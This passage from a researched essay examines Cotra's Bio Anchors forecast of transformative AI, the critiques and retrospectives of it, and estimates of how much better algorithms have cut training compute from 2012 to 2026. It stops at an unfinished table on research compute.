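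She estimated the number of examples from scaling laws, which relate it to the number of parameters. The seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length, are roughly how long the system must act before its performance can be measured. A next-word prediction can be scored almost at once, while it may take ten years to see whether a new company has succeeded. In the middle of her short-horizon range, an example lasts 32 seconds. About 3 × 10^13 such examples at 10^16 operations a second come to 10^31 FLOP.

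The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A system might learn most of the concepts it needed by predicting text, and then need little extra training for longer tasks. Or it might need many examples lasting months or years before it could learn new skills as people do. She therefore used three ranges of horizon length, and added three estimates made on a different basis.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
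|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes by about age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network; examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale network with one parameter for each byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network; examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network; examples of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
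| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | Higher | 10% |

The evolution anchor treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra multiplied 10^21 worms by 10^4 FLOP/s each and by the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, which gives 10^41 FLOP. For the genome anchor, she assumed researchers might search for a compact set of rules that grows into a large network, as evolution did. She doubted this anchor because a mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's. If the anchor were right, about $2 million would have been enough to train a system to learn new video games as quickly as a person does, but nobody had built one.

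These amounts all assume the methods of 2020. Cotra's definitions also still include part of the old software lag, since she was estimating how much compute researchers would need to succeed after two to five years of trying.

### From operations to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing required every two to three years. She expected spending on the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of a country's GDP.

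A training run that required 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices. If the price of computation and the amount required both halve every 2.5 years, the cost halves every 15 months and falls to about $150 billion by 2040. The largest budget would have grown to about $180 billion by then, enough to pay for the run. Each further factor of ten in the requirement adds about two and a half years, or about four once budgets grow only as fast as the economy.

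Cotra put much of her probability on larger requirements than this. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. Alexander changed several assumptions at once, including the weights, the spending limit and both halving times, and the median moved only to about 2065. But his changes partly cancelled out, because he made algorithms improve faster and computing get cheaper more slowly.

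### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is closest to Moravec's reasoning. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach its peak, it does 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra pointed out that this was only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft.

She thought 10^24 would be too little and raised it a thousandfold, for several reasons. Existing systems learned far more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had read 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. Her colleague Paul Christiano had also compared human products with their natural counterparts and found that the human ones typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times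 as much to make. Their disadvantage in energy use was smaller.

Cotra's strongest argument was that if transformative AI could be trained for a few times the roughly $1 million spent training AlphaStar, some rich company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out training requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP.

Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP soon afterwards. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. PaLM could explain jokes and write short programs, and it solved 58% of a set of school arithmetic problems when it wrote out its steps. These abilities were impressive for the time but far from human-level AI. Llama 3.1 was later trained with 38 times the lifetime figure and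 was not human-level either.

So a lifetime's worth of operations was not enough with the methods of 2022. But PaLM used those operations differently from a person. It needed only a few trillion operations a second to produce text at the speed of speech, hundreds of times fewer than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and it read about 260 lifetimes' worth of text. Nobody has trained a network with the brain's estimated speed on one lifetime of experience, so PaLM's training didn't test whether a machine could learn as a child does.

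Cotra said the lifetime anchor was most likely to be right if a network doing only 10^11 or 10^12 operations a second were enough, with training examples lasting a few seconds. She thought so small a network was "quite unlikely" to suffice. Language models have been closer to that description than to her brain-scale networks. If one of them becomes human-level, her estimate of the compute needed to run such a system will have been much too high.

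### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky (2021) thought that replacing the brain's speed with the computation needed for training repeated Moravec's mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that forecasters can plot only one of the three things that determine when human-level AI arrives, which is how much computing power people have. The other two are how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power human-level AI requires at each level of that knowledge.

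A biological estimate of how much computation evolution needed does not show how much people with the knowledge of 2020 or 2040 would need, because evolution's methods were unlike an engineer's. He argues that measuring the brain more carefully or averaging six biological estimates would not help.

Yudkowsky compared this with a forecast based on energy. Nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because machines and brains obviously use energy in different ways. He argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that a forecast based on computation sounds more plausible only because people know less about how brains compute.

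Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that he would take an energy forecast seriously if, for example, AI improved steadily as it used more power and no better measure were available. Astral Codex Ten quotes his view that computation is the better measure, since extra power is mainly useful for doing more of it. The scaling laws support him on this point, but they do not answer the other half of Yudkowsky's objection, because they do not show that the brain's total computation is the right target.

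Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's assumption to the past. If better algorithms only halve the computing power needed every two or three years, then 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he did not believe. The earlier estimate for the Go program Crazy Stone supports his doubt, since the program would probably have remained well short of AlphaGo even with 1,202 processors.

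One reply was that adding compute improves each method within a certain range but helps little beyond it. Mark Xu suggested in a comment that new algorithms mainly extend this range. Near the top of the old method's range, the new method saves only a modest amount of compute, but it can keep improving after the old one stalls. Carl Shulman added that researchers' computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasts should put compute first.

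Xu's reply explains why old methods fail Yudkowsky's test, but it also weakens the forecast, because a steady rate of algorithmic progress then depends on someone finding a new method each time the old one reaches its limit. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, took the reply to mean that researchers always find a good algorithm soon after the hardware for it arrives. She found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

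### A latest date rather than a likely one

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky had called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative. His main answer to Yudkowsky was that the anchors give a rough upper limit on the date, not a precise estimate. Once people can afford to train a brain-scale network by brute force, he argued, they will probably either do so or have found something cheaper. New ideas would bring the date forward, but the limit would still be useful.

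Yudkowsky objected that this holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size Cotra calculated, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His imagined opponent replies that if the method might never work, the date could be too early, so Yudkowsky cannot also say that it is predictably too late. Yudkowsky granted that there was "some justice to that", but said that he learned little from the biological estimate and had other reasons to think the dates were too late.

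If we read the forecast as an upper limit, AI arriving early would not prove it wrong, but the forecast becomes less useful to someone who wants to know when to expect AI. Cotra herself treated her dates as a central estimate. She expected undiscovered methods to make them too late, and obstacles other than compute, such as a shortage of data or slow safety testing, to make them too early.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the history of flight to defend comparisons with biology. He imagined two people arguing in the late nineteenth century. One says birds are too complicated and efficient for engineers to match soon. The other expects aeroplanes to follow once engines produce as much power for their weight as birds do, which will happen shortly. The second person would have been right without understanding how birds fly.

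The analogy, like Moravec's remark that anything will fly with enough power, implies that flight had to wait mainly for better engines. But Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed on both attempts in 1903, although its engine weighed roughly the same as the Wright brothers' and had about four times the power. The Wrights flew that December because they had better propellers and a way to control the aircraft. Engine power was a good guide to the decade of the first flight, but knowledge of aircraft design decided who succeeded. Kokotajlo's case is therefore stronger for forecasts to within a decade or two than for more exact ones. It also depends on choosing the right quantity to forecast from, which was easier once aeroplanes existed.

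### Scoring the forecast

By February 2026, most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022. The post examines why the original Bio Anchors forecast was about twenty years too late even though its assumptions were mostly good.

Alexander relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's model with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Open Philanthropy had published Davidson's model, which extended Cotra's by letting AI systems speed up AI research. Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computing. They had made a smaller error in ignoring the lengthening of training runs, and a serious one in expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year,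 when the later estimate was 200%.

Alexander gives 3.6 as the yearly growth factor for two different things. The first is physical compute in Epoch's data, and multiplying it by 3.0 for algorithms gives his total of 10.7, apart from rounding. The second is the *effective* compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. This second use is harder to account for, because Davidson's original settings give about 2.5. Cotra's assumptions imply different rates before and after 2025, when she expected growth in spending to slow. The table shows her rates, calculated from the trends in Alexander's earlier summary, with AlphaStar's $1 million in 2019 as the starting point for spending.

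| Growth factor per year | Cotra, to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch's later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 4 | About 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | About 1.3 | About 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | About 5 | About 2.4 | 10.7 |

Cotra's forecast was about right on physical compute through 2025 and fell short only because it underestimated algorithmic progress. The difference between algorithmic gains of 1.3x and 3.0x a year compounds to a factor of 65 over five years. In the earlier example of a 10^33 FLOP requirement, changing only the algorithmic rate moves the date from 2040 to 2030.

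Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognizing images halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not measure progress on it directly, as they could on a fixed benchmark. That adjustment accounts for about a third of her error on a logarithmic scale. The rest arose because progress on AlexNet's task was slower than the later estimate for leading systems. Alexander attributes this slower progress to the task being easy, so that researchers had already found most of the large reductions in compute.

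At least two critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, and added in passing that its figure for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. That made her forecast overconfident, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast made in 2026.

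### Was the requirement wrong too?

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but Crox made two changes. The faster growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the training compute required by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and that change alone moved the date to 2032. He based the lower requirement on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and an estimate of how much more compute the rest would take, rather than on biology.

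This supports an objection in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to the retrospective. It argues that the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological anchors, which Yudkowsky had attacked, with his own estimates. He kept the comparison between a rising supply of effective compute and the amount required, which is close to Yudkowsky's picture of two curves that cross.

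Nobody yet knows the right compute requirement, so it remains uncertain whether Cotra's was wrong. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year after GPT-3, the largest run of mid-2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is well above the median of her lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of her short-horizon median. At the same pace, developers would reach the short-horizon median in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median in early 2031.

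Faster growth therefore makes the choice of anchor less important. At Cotra's later rate of 2.4-fold a year, the 3,000-fold difference between those two medians would take about nine years to cross, compared with less than three and a half at 10.7-fold. Alexander adds that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. He is unsure whether this is a strength of the method or luck.

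He also thinks that recent systems have ruled out the shortest horizons. By early 2026 they could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but they were not human-level. But Cotra's effective horizon is the length of the examples a system needs in training, not the length of the tasks it can complete. A system trained mainly on short examples might still learn to finish long tasks. If so, the fact that systems can complete longer and longer tasks would be evidence for her short-horizon anchor.

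Yudkowsky suspected that the date itself reflected Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, since Cotra's median was about thirty years from 2020. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to them, the line gave a date further off than Cotra's, though after he dropped all forecasts beyond 2100, the median forecast was 25 years away. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised the suspicion again in 2026, noting that Cotra's later update made about five changes to shorten her timelines, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. With so many adjustable numbers, a forecaster who had used the right rate in 2020 might have changed something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Nobody has shown that Cotra did this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that correcting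 one number would have produced the right forecast at the time.

### Does the error favour the algorithm view?

Cotra's largest error was to underrate algorithms, which supports the critics who said forecasters paid too much attention to hardware. Under her assumptions for the years after 2025, better algorithms would supply about 30% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. In Epoch's figures they supplied about 46%, which a forecaster who tracked only chips and budgets would have missed.

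Physical compute still contributed slightly more than half, however, and the strong form of the algorithm claim held up less well than the moderate one. McCarthy had expected progress to wait for fundamental ideas whose arrival nobody could predict, but the gains after 2020 were large and fairly regular, and they came while developers were also using several times more compute each year. The 200% figure also depends on how researchers measure algorithmic progress, and some of that progress may have required more compute.

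Yudkowsky had expected a more disruptive change than a faster trend. He thought that if human-level AI took until 2040, its makers would use a method that nobody knew in 2021. By February 2026, Alexander had identified only one break in the trends since Cotra's report. Around 2024, developers began having models do much more computation while working on an answer, which let the models complete longer tasks. Alexander did not consider this the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky had described.

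The change has come by a weaker standard that Yudkowsky also set. He wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut training costs by more than half in two years. At Epoch's rate, better algorithms cut them to a ninth in two years. His example of a small shift was mixture-of-experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. He did not expect it to succeed, but many leading models had adopted it by 2025.

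Yudkowsky's broader argument for early dates did not require a new paradigm. He argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly, or researchers who found it too slow would look for something better before 2050. Alexander thinks the first is happening. That supports Yudkowsky's dates but counts against his guess that GPT-3's design would soon stop improving. Nobody has tested that guess exactly as he stated it, because the later models also changed the design and the training.

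## 2012 to 2026: measuring what algorithms contributed

The threefold yearly gain that made Cotra's dates look too late comes from comparing how much compute people needed to reach the same performance in successive years. If one network needed 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score in 2015 and a newer design needed 250 in 2018, the newer design has a compute-equivalent gain of four, and the compute required fell by half every 18 months.

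### Hardware, spending and methods

Effective compute grows because developers spend more, chips get cheaper and methods improve. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training leading language models rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar's worth of AI chips does 49% more computation each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports. The table also includes a threefold gain from better methods.

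| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending | 3.5 | 1.81 | 46% |
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 | 0.58 | 14% |
| Better methods | 3 | 1.58 | 40% |
| Together | 15.6 | 3.97 | 100% |

Cheaper chips, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil projected, contribute least. Most of the growth in compute comes from larger budgets. The share for methods depends on how fast methods improve, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year across all stages of training, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, methods would supply 58% of the doublings instead of 40%.

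Multiplying the factors also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at any scale.

### Old programs on new machines

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial optimization and machine learning. To estimate what better algorithms had contributed, she mostly subtracted the probable contribution of faster hardware from the total improvement. Algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

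She warned that these figures were probably optimistic, because people write about the problems on which progress has been fast. In regular competitions, programs for SAT, a kind of logic problem, improved by 5% to 15% a year. Surveys that used problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress.

A SAT program looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new programs on old and new computers, much as AI Impacts had proposed for AI. Each program had 15 minutes per problem on a set of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each of six programs solved.

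| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs from 1996 to 2003 | 37, 48 and 73 | 71, 76 and 93 |
| Three programs from 2016 to 2019 | 77, 98 and 106 | 188, 190 and 195 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but more than half of the improvement in the table required both a new program and a new machine. If we compare the best program in each group, the new computer alone raised the score from 73 to 93, and new software alone raised it from 73 to 106. Those gains total 53, while the two changes together added 122. Part of the extra gain may be due to the mix of easy and hard problems in the set, since a small speedup can bring many problems of similar difficulty under the time limit at once.

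### A 44-fold saving in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer image classifiers only until each matched AlexNet, from 2012. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. EfficientNet, from 2019, reached that score with 44 times less computation, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as much computation. The computation needed to match AlexNet had therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

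Cotra had relied on this result, but small choices affected it considerably. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown made the newer networks' learning rate fall smoothly instead of in sudden steps, the measured savings often grew two- to fourfold. The rate of progress also differed between tasks. In translation, a design from 2017 needed 61 times less compute than one from 2014.

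Hernandez and Brown then combined their result with the growth of the largest training runs, which used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. Methods had improved 25-fold by 2018, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. That is about 23 doublings, of which fewer than five came from better methods. They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

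### Estimates from published language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the 2022 scaling law and replaced the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D* with

*N* × e^(*gt*) and *D* × e^(*ht*),

where *t* is the time in years, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each piece of text go further. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (*g* + *h*) years. Their estimate was about eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year.

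At this rate, better methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, accounting for nearly 60% of the combined doublings. But the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold saving.

Models that used better methods usually also used more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that the two are linked because a laboratory can see from small experiments how good its methods are before it decides how much compute to use. If laboratories with unusually good methods also choose larger runs, the formula attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods. According to Epoch AI, the resulting error could go in either direction, and the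 true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by measuring the effect of compute only within families of models that share a recipe. They first combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number, *C*, and then fitted

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But only twelve models determine *k*. Taken one at a time, the families give yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

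*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models using MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. The same calculation for a mathematics test gave an 11-fold reduction. Some companies also got far more out of their compute than others.

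They attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That share is probably too high for ordinary progress, because they compared Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. At the trend rate of fivefold growth a year, compute would increase only about 25-fold in two years. Better methods mattered much more for reducing the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities. Among the major developers, the smallest model able to reach a modest score needed one-fiftieth as much compute by the end of the period.

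### Looking for the inventions behind the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify by experiment the improvements behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, and removed later improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed each time. Most of the improvements had each reduced compute by less than a factor of two. With all of them in place, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading earlier design for text. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for things they could not test, such as better training text, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

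They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew because its loss fell faster as compute increased. If the trend continues up to the budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, even an early Transformer would need 352 times less compute than an LSTM.

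The other change whose benefit grows with scale was to enlarge the network and its training text at the same rate, as Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computation to enlarge the network. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. A network too large for its text has too few examples to set its parameters well, and one too small cannot learn as much from the text as a larger one would.

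The new advice counts as algorithmic progress because a developer who follows it reaches the same loss with less compute, even though it requires no new network design. At the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, the two recipes need nearly the same compute. The new one saves more on larger networks, and by 2023 the saving had reached 3.7-fold according to Gundlach and colleagues, within the range of 2 to 4 that Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024. The change is visible in finished models, where training tokens per parameter rose from fewer than 1.5 in PaLM (2022) to about 39 in Llama 3.1.

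These two changes and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold each year. Measured in doublings, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the better balance for 16%. The total is smaller than the earlier 22,000-fold figure by a factor of 6.5. Better training text or many small inventions might explain the gap.

### Dividing the credit

A gain that grows with scale cannot be credited to algorithms or compute alone. Suppose a new method needs 10 times less compute than an old one when the old one uses 10^17 FLOP, and 100 times less when the old one uses 10^22. A developer who goes from the old method at 10^16 FLOP to the new method at 10^20 raises effective compute a millionfold, because matching the result with the old method would take 10^22 FLOP. There are two correct ways to divide this gain. If the developer changes the method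 first, the new method contributes a factor of 10 and the extra compute a factor of 100,000. If the developer adds the compute first, the extra compute contributes a factor of 10,000 and the new method a factor of 100.

Ho and colleagues had faced a similar problem in 2024 and averaged each factor's contribution over the possible orders. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute, depending on which models they compared. But averaging is a convention for dividing the credit and does not reveal a true division.

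In the same example, if budgets keep growing fourfold a year after everyone has adopted the new method, its measured advantage over the old one rises by about 40% a year without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of comparison can determine whether any progress is measured. In their hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers.

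This counts against the strong claim that the right idea would have made old machines sufficient. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic improvements may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. The most important idea of the period would have done relatively little for someone with a small computer. Algorithms still mattered for developers with large budgets, because spending a 2023 budget on LSTMs would have achieved far less for the money.

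The exact figures are much less certain than the general pattern. Epoch AI reports that the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the line by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the line's slope would change the result a lot, and so might better-tuned LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale.

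### Better text or better networks?

Better training text may explain some of that improvement. Most estimates of algorithmic progress include its effect, because a model trained on better text needs less compute to reach the same performance. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text accounts for most of the gain.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small networks with different combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. Patel and Han caution that small networks may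 benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones do, and that many changes to the recipe served mainly to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit their experiment was too small to show.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

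| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments with recipes and text from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by about 230 models | 2.8-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | One multiple-choice test, 809 models | About 3.5-fold |
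| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, three Llama families | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all stages of training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | About 60-fold |

The lowest estimate means that the compute requirement halves every 18 months, and the highest means that it halves every two months. Three well-known estimates fall in the middle of the range, with halving times of six to eight months, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they describe different things, and that one of them describes the cost of running a model, not of training it.

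### Work after pretraining

Most of these estimates mainly reflect pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. Developers then train the network further, for example by rewarding correct solutions. Since late 2024 they have used this further training to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An estimate based on text prediction, like the one from 2024, leaves out all of this further training.

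Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. But o1 uses more compute for every answer, and with enough users that extra compute could outweigh the saving in training. Developers publish too little about how much compute they use after pretraining for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate of improvement.

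Distillation, in which a small network learns from the output of a large one, can make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. One such small network, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small network's training, so this appears as a gain of more than thirtyfold. The small network's developer does use less compute, but someone had to train the large one first. Gains from distillation may therefore be good evidence of how quickly other developers can catch up, but weak evidence of the compute needed to reach a new level of performance in the first place.

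### Levels the old method cannot reach

The choice of target can matter as much as that of models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that an easier or harder target could change the rate Hernandez and Brown found by a factor of about ten. As in chess, better methods seem to contribute little to reaching an easy target and almost everything to reaching a hard one. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this too, but in their data the halving time for a considerably harder target was 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet's score.

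In the extreme case, the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, so it would need infinite compute and the efficiency gain has no meaningful value. Even when the old method might eventually reach the target, nobody is likely to pay for the experiment. Hernandez and Brown guessed that DeepMind's 2013 video-game program could easily have needed 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute to play Go as well. In such cases, they recommend comparing whole curves of performance against compute instead of quoting a single ratio.

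Their 44-fold figure has the same limitation because it starts with AlexNet. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so they couldn't measure what it saved over older methods, and the total leaves that saving out. They thought new abilities of this kind might represent a further 100-fold gain or more. That estimate is speculative, but the omission matters for McCarthy's side of the dispute. He was asking for ideas that would make new abilities possible, and the standard measurement begins only after someone has found such ideas.

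## 2024 to 2026: does finding better algorithms itself require compute?

Researchers often find better algorithms by training many networks and seeing which does best, which requires compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress treat algorithms and compute as separate. To the extent that researchers find algorithms this way, a shortage of compute also holds back algorithms, and the hardware camp and the algorithm camp are partly describing the same obstacle.

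Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that progress takes both researchers, who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computers, which run the tests. Without compute, the ideas stay untested. Reddy had met this problem with speech recognition in the 1970s, when he could judge a design choice only by building it into a complete system. Hooker's hardware lottery is about which ideas suit the available chips, whereas this argument is about how many ideas researchers have the compute to test.

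### What experiments cost

AI companies publish little about their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a report by The Information that in 2024 OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that laboratories often devote a large part of their compute to experiments, but gives no figure.

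At OpenAI's ratio, the research budget would cover less than half of a repeat of the year's training, but it would cover more than 300 trials, each a thousandth the size of that year's training. How much a laboratory can learn from its experiments therefore depends on whether small trials predict the results of large ones.

Some important methods have come from small trials. AlexNet trained in less than a week on two graphics cards. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the more recent example of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights. It came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024 Muon cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. At half an hour a run, one machine can test nearly 50 variants a day.

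Small trials work less well for methods that save more compute at larger scales, and Epoch AI thinks a handful of these methods may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Some still show up in small trials. The Transformer, for example, already had a clear advantage over the LSTM in small networks. But the better balance between network size and amount of training text saved almost nothing at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, so experiments at those sizes gave little sign that their advice was wrong.

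### When thinking can replace experiments

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for the research effort *F* that a laboratory gets from compute *K* and labour *L*. With equal weight on both inputs, it is

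*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, and AI then supplies more labour while the compute for experiments stays the same. The table shows how many times faster research goes.

| Ease of replacing experiments with thinking | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
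|---|---|---|---|
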